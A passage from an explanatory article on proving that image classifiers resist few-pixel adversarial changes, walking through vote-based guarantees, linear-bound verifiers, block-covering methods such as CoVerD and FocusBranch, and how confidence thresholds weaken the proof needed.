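where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels out of n. For five pixels this is 22%, so the lead must be more than 44 points. Keeping fewer pixels makes the guarantee stronger but the images harder to recognise. The owner also can't run every possible selection. In practice the vote shares are estimates from a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

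A reject option halves the lead needed to prevent accepted errors. One pixel can change the difference between "cat" and "dog" by at most 9.8 points. If the system answers only when the winning label leads by more than 4.9 points, turning an accepted "cat" into an accepted "dog" requires a change of more than 9.8 points. The attacker could still force a rejection.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

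The other way is to calculate how far the margin of an existing network can fall. A verifier replaces the network with a linear formula that never exceeds the true margin for any allowed change. Because the formula is linear, each pixel can lower the result by at most a fixed amount, and the worst change to a few pixels uses the ones that can lower it most.

Suppose the formula gives 1.5 for the original image, and the pixels with the largest effects can lower it by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Three changed pixels can lower it to

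1.5 − (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.2.

The true margin stays positive, so no change to three pixels can alter the label. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, prove that this sum is the exact minimum of the formula for changes to a few pixels. They compare it with a looser calculation that multiplies the largest effect by the number of pixels. In the example, the looser calculation gives 1.5 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.3, which is negative and so can't rule out a label change. Both calculations give 0.9 for one pixel, so the exact minimum is an improvement only when two or more pixels change.

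The linear formula becomes less accurate as it has to cover more possible changes. When it fails, a verifier divides the problem into smaller cases. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to handle separately, so verifiers work with larger blocks:

1. Choose blocks of pixels so that every set of five lies inside at least one block.
2. For each block, calculate how far the margin can fall if the attacker can change only pixels in that block.
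3. If the margin stays positive, the block is safe. If not, divide it into smaller blocks and try again.
4. If a block of only five pixels still fails, use an exact solver, which either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the first step. Four pixels numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, but the three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all of them, so three proofs can replace six.

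*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a verifier that can mix blocks of different sizes. It cut average running time by a factor of up to 5.1 compared with earlier work. Adding Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's calculation made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

Deng and colleagues loosened the requirement that all the changed pixels lie in one block. With a budget of five, for example, one case can cover every attack that changes at least two pixels inside a block and up to three anywhere else. Their verifier first tests a sample of cases to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be fastest. The table gives its results for five changed pixels, as shares of what they call "candidate instances", next to those of CoVerD with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's calculation:

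| Type of network | FocusBranch | Average time | Best earlier verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 87.2% | 75 seconds | 42.5% |
| Convolutional | 85.9% | 151 seconds | 61.4% |

An image that passes at five pixels is also safe from every one-pixel attack. However, Deng and colleagues tested mainly small grey pictures of digits and clothes, and only ten colour images from CIFAR-10. None of their 13 networks was for ImageNet photographs, so the results don't show that the method can handle the networks people use for large images.

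A one-pixel budget is much easier to divide into cases, because the blocks don't need to overlap. The 32 rows of a CIFAR-10 image cover every possible one-pixel change. If the proof fails for every row, the verifier must examine 1,024 single pixels, each with three colour values that can vary. The exact solver handles all of a pixel's colours in one calculation, so it doesn't need to try 17 billion variants. How long that takes depends on the size of the network.

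A fast enough verifier would make it practical to apply the strict rule from the previous section, which rejects every picture whose label one pixel could change. The rule would still reject just as many clean pictures, because a proof doesn't make the network more robust.

A verifier needs a weaker proof when it is combined with a confidence threshold. A wrong answer can pass a threshold of 0.9 only if the margin is −2.2 or lower. Suppose the formula gives a margin of 1.5 for a clean picture and the most influential pixel can lower it by 3. One pixel may then be able to change the label by lowering the margin to −1.5, but no one-pixel change can produce a wrong answer that the threshold accepts.
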